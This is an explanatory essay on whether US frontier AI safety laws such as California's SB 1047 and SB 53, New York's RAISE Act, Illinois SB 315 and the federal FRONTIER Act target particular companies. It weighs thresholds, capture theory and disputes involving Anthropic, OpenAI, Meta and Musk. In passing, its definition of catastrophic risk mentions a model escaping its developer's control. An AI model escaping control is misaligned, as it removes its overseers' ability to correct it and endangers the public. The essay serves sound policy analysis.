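# How to judge whether an AI safety law was aimed at particular companies

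## Frontier AI safety laws and what it means for one to target a company

A Michigan bill on advanced AI, H.B. 4668, would cover any developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous 12 months. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, those criteria "seem to be aimed at covering DeepSeek-R1", a Chinese company's model that purportedly cost only $6 million.

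Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the developers of the most capable AI models to prevent rare but very large harms. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, bills are pending in Congress, and the European Union has its own rules. Few companies build such models, so each law applies to only a few, and almost every proposal has been accused of targeting particular companies. Judging whether that accusation is true first requires defining what it means for a law to target a company.

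### Frontier models, training computation and thresholds

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and most American measures now follow the wording of California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. SB 53 defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model that is trained on a broad set of data and adaptable to many different tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

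Training is the stage at which computers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, called FLOPs (floating-point operations), and training computation is the total number performed. Writers on these laws often confuse this total with operations per second, which is a speed. 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a machine performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to complete that many. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

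These laws address what SB 53 calls catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

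A threshold is a number in a law above which its duties apply. Legislators would like to regulate dangerous abilities, but nobody can measure those in a model that does not yet exist, whereas a developer can estimate computation before training begins. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which, as CSIS notes, remains the reference point for most state bills.

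The amount of computation used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, he objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous. The legislature accepted part of this objection in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

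Many of the measures add a financial threshold, based on training cost or revenue. Training cost is another rough proxy for capability, though it changes with the price of chips. Revenue has little to do with capability, and a revenue threshold mainly exempts companies that could not easily bear the heavier duties. SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as a developer of a frontier model whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates (companies under common control), exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

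### The main measures

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training computation, with a lower line for fine-tuned models | Keep a safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents |
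| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective January 2027 | The same two lines, for models with a link to New York; academic research at universities is exempt | As in California, with incident reports due within 72 hours and registration with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective January 2027 | The same two lines | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | The Senate passed it in July 2026; the House and governor had still to agree in August | "Large frontier developers" | Yearly audit; outside evaluation of the models at least every 120 days |
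| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill before the House since July 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Safety framework and yearly audit; continuing outside assessment for the top tier |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Providers of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the European AI Office designates | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the systems |

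SB 53 requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a basic transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models in internal use. CSIS describes the law as covering only models from developers above the threshold, but the statute's text also covers developers below it. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, reads the New York law as having the same two tiers and finds the two laws' scope identical except for the New York link and the university exemption.

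Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same $500 million threshold. Illinois adds a yearly audit, which begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

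The Massachusetts provisions are part of an economic development bill. *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), the amendment that added the audits and evaluations, would give outside evaluators access to a developer's most capable models, whereas the Illinois auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework. An earlier Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, used California's two thresholds. In August, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the House and Governor Maura Healey had yet to accept the proposal. New legislative rules allow a vote on such negotiated bills after the old July deadline, as *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) explained. *United States* (Tam), a survey of the field from late November, lists California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, but not Massachusetts, as the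 states with obligations in place.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses a different financial test. It defines a large developer as one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The top tier starts above $5 billion in revenue and at $10 billion in spending. A laboratory with high spending and low revenue could therefore owe the heavier federal duties but not California's. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind, and Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what that clause is for. On 19 November Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, changed course and published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's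 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found that no new bill text had followed.

### Five meanings of "target"

People who say that one of these laws targets a company may mean any of five things.

- The law names the firm (naming). The text alone settles this. The measures in the table describe their subjects by numbers and general terms, and none of them names a company. The EU's power to designate a particular model comes nearest, and there an official would do the naming after the law was made.
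- The criteria fit one firm (tailoring). This is the suspicion about Michigan. The bill's $5 million floor lies just under the purported cost of DeepSeek-R1, and CSIS suggests that the $100 million test may be there to count the experiments that led up to it. Even so, any American developer that passes both tests would come under the bill too. If CSIS is right, the drafters stretched a class until it took in DeepSeek, which is a weaker thing than drawing a class with one member.
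- The authors knew whom the law would cover (foreknowledge). They could have written down the list of companies on the day they chose the number.
- The authors meant to harm a firm (hostility). The burden on the company was something they wanted, and more than a cost they accepted for the sake of safety.
- The authors meant to help a firm's rival (favouritism). Here the company under the law may be almost incidental, because the point is who gains when it slows down. A split such as the one over Massachusetts, where Anthropic supports the proposal and OpenAI opposes it, invites this reading without proving it.

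Of the five, foreknowledge is the easiest to establish where intentions are in question, and it carries the least weight. Representative Jay Obernolte's press release for the FRONTIER Act, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), quotes the cosponsor Scott Franklin praising the bill for "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". He plainly had particular companies in mind. But the bill names nobody, and its tiers are open to any developer whose spending and revenue grow large enough, so there is neither naming nor a class of one. His remark doesn't establish hostility or favouritism either, because a legislator who wished every company well but believed that the danger lies in the most powerful models would draw a similar line and know the same names.

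Ordinary usage blurs these differences. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a neutral explainer, describes the law's definitions as written "to target this select set of developers", where "target" means only that their scope is narrow. Political speech is harder to classify. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he warned against allowing "a handful of actors to evade accountability", according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The remark is unfriendly in tone and shows that he thought of the industry as a few companies. But it is poor evidence of hostility in the sense above, because he singled out no company and lawmakers usually regulate companies to hold them accountable.

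### Purpose, motive and effect

Much of the dispute over these laws comes from confusing purpose, motive and effect. A law's purpose is what it was meant to achieve, as far as a reader can infer from its text, design and history. Motive is why an individual legislator, official or lobbyist acted. A law's effect is whom it burdens or benefits, regardless of what anyone intended.

A legislature's declarations are the first evidence of a law's purpose. In SB 53, the legislature declared a need to follow the frontier of AI research and warn of serious risks, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But legislators write such declarations knowing that critics and judges will read them, so a law's working provisions are better evidence, particularly those that legislators would have written differently if they were targeting a company. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology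 to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they still apply to developers at the frontier. If the legislature acted on that advice, the law could stop covering a company that fell behind and start covering a newcomer. Someone who wanted to burden a particular firm would have little reason to include such a review.

A law's design can also be evidence against its stated purpose. The FRONTIER Act would direct a new Commerce Department official to fit the thresholds to the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but the official could only raise them. If a company learned to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, the official could not extend the law to cover it. The European AI Office can designate a model that falls below the EU's threshold. A power only to raise thresholds fits the purpose of sparing smaller firms better than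 the purpose of following risk, but it does not suggest that the law was aimed at any one company.

Establishing motive requires evidence about people, such as letters, private messages, testimony, records of meetings and donations. Even with all of this evidence, it may be hard to identify a legislature's motive, because its members can vote for the same bill for different reasons. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). One senator may have feared engineered pathogens, another may have wanted to please a company with offices in the district, and a third may have followed the party leadership. Proof of the second senator's reason would be little evidence of why the other 36 voted for the bill. A company's reason for supporting a bill also doesn't become the legislature's reason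 for passing it unless something in the record connects the two.

A law's effect is a question of fact about the market, and it can change while the law stays the same. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in estimates by the research group Epoch AI, all from xAI or OpenAI. Official lists will soon supplement these estimates. New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a list of the large developers that have filed with it, and the FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal registry. A law's effect also includes any benefit to the companies it regulates. For example, companies that had to meet a single federal standard would benefit if it replaced several state ones.

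A law's narrow effect alone is weak evidence of its purpose. The law would fall on a few leading developers whether legislators wrote it to address risk or to target those developers. A feature that the stated risk cannot explain, such as a number with no safety reason behind it or an exemption that happens to fit one competitor, would be better evidence of targeting. Michigan's $5 million floor is ambiguous, because a legislator could have chosen it after learning from DeepSeek-R1 that cheap models can be powerful, or simply to bring a Chinese company under the law.

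## The claim that the laws are written to help one company against its rivals

The best-known charge of favouritism came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a regulated firm shapes a rule to serve itself and not the public. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

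Sacks was answering Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a talk published the day before, Clark likened AI systems to mysterious creatures and said he was deeply afraid. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The talk mentions no bill, but a dispute over state laws lay behind the exchange. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on such laws. Anthropic called it "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed California's SB 53 (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). No other major AI company publicly supported that bill, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

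Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, that it had backed a state law only because Congress had not acted, and that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied at more length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He argued that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that hurting start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

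That last point applies only to start-ups that build products on Claude and so buy from Anthropic. A start-up that trains its own frontier model, or gives one away, competes with Anthropic. The exemption is also narrower than Amodei's summary suggests, because smaller developers of frontier models still have lighter duties under SB 53.

Sacks's word "principally" is hard to reconcile with the order of events. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already got SB 1047 through the California Senate in May 2024. The following month, Amodei said in an interview that such regulation was premature (Goldman 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, about three weeks before the governor signed it. Anthropic may have helped pass the bill and shape its text, but Wiener's campaign began without its involvement.

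### The same charge against SB 1047

In 2024 the critics had named a larger group of beneficiaries. *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that SB 1047 would shut out challengers and entrench a few giants. The first version of the bill covered models above 10^26 FLOP and models of similar performance, which could have included much cheaper ones. Amendments removed the performance test and added a training-cost threshold of $100 million. The commentary argued that these changes were insufficient because the reporting duties would still burden developers with little money and a new state office could demand compliance from companies of any size.

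This claim is weak when applied to direct burdens, because a developer with little money does not spend $100 million on training a model. The commentary's argument about open models is better. Some companies, such as Meta, publish the weights of their models, and start-ups can build on them without paying for the training. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such start-ups, warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and chill small businesses downstream. Opponents said that developers would fear liability for what others did with their models. If that fear led Meta to keep its weights private, a start-up far below every threshold would lose a free model and might have to buy access to a closed one from another company.

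Wiener responded by pointing to the bill's opponents. The big technology companies "have not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", he said at a public event that Transformer's *Wiener* reported. The trade association TechNet and the AI Alliance, a group that Meta and IBM back, both opposed it. He also promised amendments to protect open models. The duty to be able to shut a model down would apply only to copies in the developer's possession, and a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had substantially fine-tuned. He said he had rejected calls to make companies obtain a licence before training very large models.

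This opposition is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole was behind the bill. It is weaker evidence against favouritism within the industry, since Meta, one of the opponents, was the kind of open developer that critics expected the bill to hurt. OpenAI's position is harder for the critics to explain. It sold access to closed models, so by their reasoning it should have benefited, but it publicly opposed the bill in August 2024 and argued that such rules should come from the federal government (Fortune, 2024).

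### How a regulated company can gain from a rule

The economist George Stigler gave the capture claim its classic form in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate the article with the idea. Stigler argued that a government can help or hurt any industry because it can forbid, compel, tax and pay. A rule that favours an industry brings each of its few firms a large gain and costs each of millions of customers very little, so the firms have reason to organise and the customers mostly do not. Politicians need votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire their regulation and benefit most from it.

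One of the favours he listed was control over the entry of new rivals. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the standard example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new trunk airline in 40 years. Wiener's refusal to require licences matters because officials can keep a new company out by denying it a licence, which a duty to publish a document doesn't let them do.

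Stigler's theory concerns how an industry gains at its customers' expense. A better account of how one firm gains at another's expense comes from the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who argued in 1983 that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs even when its own costs rise too. Suppose a rule adds $1 per unit to a large firm's costs and $4 per unit to those of its smaller rivals. The rivals cut back, and the market price rises by $2. The large firm now earns $1 more per unit, so its profit rises if it sells as many units as before. The strategy requires the price to rise by more than the firm's own cost per unit. Unlike a company that sells at a loss to ruin a competitor, a company using this strategy need not lose money first, and it gains even if its rivals survive.

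Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they do not grow with sales. Because a fixed cost does not change the cost of one more sale, it hurts a rival mainly by keeping it out of the market, driving it out, or using up money it would have spent on research. The burden depends heavily on a company's size. Conversable Economist (2022), summarising the economist Sam Peltzman's reassessment of Stigler, gives the example of US rules requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective. These rules may benefit the public on balance, but large drug companies can bear their cost far more easily than small ones.

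An example with invented figures shows what an exemption does. Suppose that a safety law costs every company it covers $5 million a year.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Middling | $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Small | $50 million | 10% | 0% |

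Without the exemption, the small company's burden is 200 times the large one's, and the law could put it out of business. With the exemption, the small company pays nothing and has a slight advantage over both others. The large company can then hurt only rivals that are above the line but much smaller than itself. No covered company can pay more than 1 per cent, or $5 million out of $500 million. For a company at the line, that share would reach 10 per cent only if compliance cost $50 million a year.

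The exemption leaves SB 53's lighter duties in place, and their cost to a small company is better compared with its training bill than with its revenue. A company with $50 million in revenue owes those duties only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs so much that investors must be paying for most of it. If the duties cost $500,000, the small company would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, 20 times the large company's share, but that is only half of one per cent of a $100 million training bill.

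A law can also change the balance between companies of equal size. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It also warned that without a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. If one developer already spends $5 million a year on such work and a rival spends nothing, making the work compulsory adds nothing to the first company's costs and $5 million to the second's. This is the kind of rise in a rival's costs that Salop and Scheffman described. A public-spirited legislator would want the same result, because it stops a company from profiting by being careless. The costs are the same whether the law was meant to hurt a rival or protect the public, so the choice between these readings depends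 on whether the work protects anyone.

### Sincere supporters and the 2026 version of the charge

The economist Bruce Yandle supplied a way to think about such mixed cases in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), an article in *Regulation*. The title refers to supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists made a respectable public case for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly profit without conspiring with the Baptists or even meeting them.

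In Yandle's terms, scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who supported SB 1047, would be the Baptists, and any developer that stood to gain would be a bootlegger. The theory predicts that a law will have sincere supporters even when it serves a private interest, so their sincerity cannot refute the capture claim. The presence of a bootlegger also doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, makes a similar point about restaurants: large chains probably find it easier to comply with food safety rules, but the public is still better off with the rules. One company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, if its leaders believe in the danger and expect to profit from the law.

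By September 2026 the accusation covered two companies. Amodei had proposed that the leading developers slow down together and admit outside evaluators to their offices, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar, replied that the two companies made up the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. If they demanded their preferred rules first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He also objected to using the same evaluators to police competitors that had not reached the frontier.

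The column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* developed this into the strongest form of the claim. It argues that an ambitious company would choose audits over legal liability, because audits are a fixed cost while liability grows with what a product does. It expects a federal approval process to hurt Meta most, since Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. It adds that investors in Anthropic, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund much of the movement that wants AI companies regulated, which in Yandle's terms would mean that the bootleggers are funding the Baptists. It also places METR, the nonprofit that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, in the same circle.

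The argument that Meta is the victim has to rest on more than the expense of an audit. Townhall puts Meta's profit for the previous year at more than $60 billion, and a $5 million audit would take less than 0.01 per cent of that. Only delay, or a rule that burdens open models more, could do serious damage. An approval queue would delay the leading companies too, so it would protect them only if Meta had to wait longer or meet a stricter test. The California, New York and Illinois laws contain no approval process, so the argument is stronger when applied to what Congress might do than to what the states have done.

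The donations are evidence of a shared interest, but an innocent motive would explain them equally well. Someone who believed that AI was dangerous might both fund campaigners and invest in the developer that seemed most careful. Amodei told his critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller competitors, and that he wants rules that leave room for open models.

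### The suspicion that a hidden rival was behind a bill

Other accusers have suspected that a competitor was behind the support for a bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, announced on 26 August 2024 that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, citing the risk to the public. Hetzner (2024) points out in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* that Musk had co-founded OpenAI, fallen out with Altman and sued the company twice. He could plausibly have wanted to burden OpenAI, though Hetzner also notes that the bill would probably have covered xAI. Musk's post cannot explain why anyone wrote the bill, because it came in the last week of the session, three months after the Senate had voted. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent advocate of SB 1047, had an earlier link to xAI, which he advised. But that connection was public by July 2024, when Goldman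 reported it, and Hendrycks's nonprofit had other funders with their own reasons to worry about AI.

The suspicion about SB 53 came up in a court case. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business, and OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena several small nonprofits that had criticised the plan. One of them, Encode, had three full-time employees and had helped to draft SB 53. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Goldman (2025) reports in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that the subpoena asked for his private communications about the bill.

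OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had sided with Musk in the lawsuit and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reported that an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the aim was to find out whether the groups' backers held stakes in rival companies. Kwon denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 and said it had only sent comments on making the bill fit with other standards.

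The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes Calvin as writing that Musk "wasn't behind SB 53", did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether he had money from Musk, he would have answered "man I wish". His subpoena concerned OpenAI's governance and investors, and he linked it to the company's restructuring, not to SB 53. In another case, OpenAI's lawyers saw a possible link to Musk because the chair of a group critical of OpenAI lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, but the owners explained that the street had once been called Tesla Street.

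Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but that the subpoenas did not "seem great". The reporting contains no evidence that Musk paid Encode. The people who deny a payment have an interest in denying it, so a full list of donors would be better proof. Even if Musk had paid Encode, that would be evidence of his motive, not the legislature's.

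### What the claim predicts

If a law was written to help one company against its rivals, most of the following should be true, and each can be checked.

- The law costs the favoured company less, in proportion to its size, than it costs the rivals it is supposed to hurt. Where small firms are exempt, the comparison has to be with other large developers or with companies just above the line. It also matters whether the favoured company is covered at all. Anthropic describes itself as subject to SB 53, but none of its models was in CSIS's count of those above the threshold, so New York's official list will be firmer evidence.
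- The provisions that hurt rivals have no good safety reason, or the drafters rejected an equally protective version that would have cost the favoured company as much.
- Letters, drafts or testimony show the company asking for those provisions before they appeared in the text. A request to exempt start-ups counts against a plan to hurt start-ups, though it leaves open a plan to hurt larger rivals.
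- The company's support follows its advantage from bill to bill. It backs fixed costs that it can easily bear, resists liability, and loses interest when a bill would burden it more than its competitors. Repeated support for rules of that last kind would be hard to reconcile with the claim.
- Once the law is in force, rivals act as though it hurts them. Developers stop training just short of 10^26 operations, for instance, or withhold open models and give the law as their reason.
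- If the alleged beneficiary is hidden, there are payments or messages between it and the bill's authors or sponsors from before the drafting. A late endorsement or a shared opponent in court would not be enough.

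## The claim that the laws single out the largest developers, and the reply that they follow risk

Other critics, without claiming that any company was favoured, object that frontier AI laws select developers by size, measured by computation, training cost or revenue. They argue that size is a poor measure of danger, so the laws burden the largest companies partly for being large. Supporters answer that the laws follow risk, and cover few companies because few build the models being regulated. Some scholars go further and argue that a law on frontier AI should openly regulate the large developers as companies.

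### Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill based its threshold on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, rather than on a system's actual risks. He thought the threshold would miss small, specialised models that might prove as dangerous as the large ones. He also thought it would catch harmless activity, because the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A large model would therefore face strict standards for "even the most basic functions".

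Lawmakers would address the complaint about small, dangerous models by extending the law to more developers, but they would address the complaint about basic functions by relieving large developers of some duties. Only a law based on direct measurements of danger could resolve both complaints, and Newsom did not describe one.

He also called the bill "well-intentioned", agreed with Senator Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and did not accuse the bill's authors of hostility to anyone. He objected that its threshold was a poor match for the danger. A poor match might suggest some other aim, but it might also mean that nobody in 2024 knew how to set a better threshold.

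The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that regulating uses was the worse option, because a state that lets companies develop unsafe systems has no way to enforce limits on what people do with them. This is persuasive for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, since a person who wants help with a biological weapon will not obey a rule about permitted uses. But it is an argument for regulating developers, and it doesn't settle whether computation is the right way to choose which ones.

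GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* reported that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". The phrase shows that he thought of the bill as one about large companies, so he knew in advance whom it would affect. A critic could take it as an admission that the bill was aimed at companies because of their size, but wanting to oversee a company is different from wanting to harm it.

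A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added one based on revenue. Its duties were much lighter than those in SB 1047, and most concerned disclosure. He probably objected less to a size threshold than to how much SB 1047 required of developers above it.

### The open-weights objection

In the debate over open models, the complaint about size concerned one company in particular, Meta. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version was by far the most powerful model that anyone could then download and modify. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train that version, less than half the amount that would have brought it under SB 1047. Meta's next generation of models could easily have exceeded that amount.

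The difficulty was that the bill, at that stage, required a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that neither its model nor any version derived from it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta trains its models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary that defended the bill, said this took less than $2.50 and 45 minutes of work. Meta cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the only sure way to comply might have been to keep the weights private, as companies that sell access to closed models already do.

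The AI Alliance complained that the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Understanding AI compared the duty to asking truck manufacturers to certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb. Corporate lawyers are cautious, it added, so even an ambiguous rule might stop a release. The market could then split into a top tier of closed models and a lower tier of much weaker open ones.

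Mowshowitz told the same publication that if the bill stopped Meta from releasing a model, that would be a sign that the release should have been stopped. He and the critics disagree about how dangerous large models are. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people, publishing its weights is reckless, and the comparison with trucks fails because no truck can do that much damage. But the bill would have given up a great deal for little benefit if the worst likely outcome is an ordinary crime.

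The objection is weaker evidence of targeting than it first appears. The duty would have burdened Meta more than OpenAI, but there was a safety reason for the difference, because users can strip the safeguards from an open model more easily than from a closed one. A burden on open models that no risk could explain would be more suspicious. The requirement to be able to shut a model down came closest to that, because no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the requirement would kill open-source AI. Brookings concedes that the wording was unclear even after an amendment in June 2024. The final amendments limited the requirement to copies that the developer controlled, as Wiener had promised, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that negligence law already applies to developers. A jury could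 still have found it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions. But a legislator who wanted to hurt Meta would have had little reason to remove the one duty that Meta could not meet.

SB 53 leaves only a small part of the problem, because it requires developers to publish information and report incidents, not to guarantee what others will do with their models. Developers must publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a model. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was before the legislature, complained that the text did not say whether someone else's modification would count. The author thought one added sentence would fix this.

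### The critique of SB 53's revenue line

The same post makes a more serious criticism of the $500 million threshold for a "large frontier developer". Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the figure includes revenue from all of a company's businesses and from its affiliates.

Two companies that train identical models, with 2 × 10^26 operations each, can have different duties. If one is the AI laboratory of a supermarket chain with $20 billion in revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases the model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. If the other is an independent start-up with $300 million in revenue, it must publish only basic facts, none of which shows whether the model can help to make a weapon. The September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection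 lists these facts as the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

Both companies must report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the committee describes the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers, and mentions no equivalent for smaller ones. The two tiers may therefore differ in penalties as well as duties.

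*More on SB 53* argues that the exemption contradicts the law's own reasoning, since a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The author attributes the exemption to Wiener's need to build a coalition. The post also gives economists' usual objections to such thresholds. A company just below the line has a reason not to grow past it, as French companies do at fifty employees, and a large company can avoid a duty by paying a small, exempt one to do the regulated work.

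The author is less worried about companies outside the AI industry. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, but almost all will license a model instead of training one. The author assumes that a company that only customises someone else's model has no obligations under SB 53, though the wording leaves some doubt because the statute counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning.

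Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a similar argument to the legislature. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, they wrote that SB 53 "should focus on model risk, not developer size". Their example was DeepSeek, a small company with an influential model. But DeepSeek-R1 was not among the three models above 10^26 operations that CSIS counted in May 2026, so removing the revenue threshold would not have brought it under the law. It shows what a computation threshold misses. A better example of what the revenue threshold lets through would be a company that had crossed 10^26 operations on investors' money before it had many customers.

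### The defence that the laws follow risk

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 were the most eager to say that it singled out the largest developers, while opponents said it favored them. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from the industry group Chamber of Progress, claimed that the bill discriminated against start-ups and gave the largest technology companies an unfair advantage. Wiener replied that "we're not looking to cover startups", as Transformer reported. Brookings wrote that perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill was that it applied directly to small businesses and academics, and that it "deliberately targets only the most well-resourced developers". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* said that the bill "squarely targets" big technology companies.

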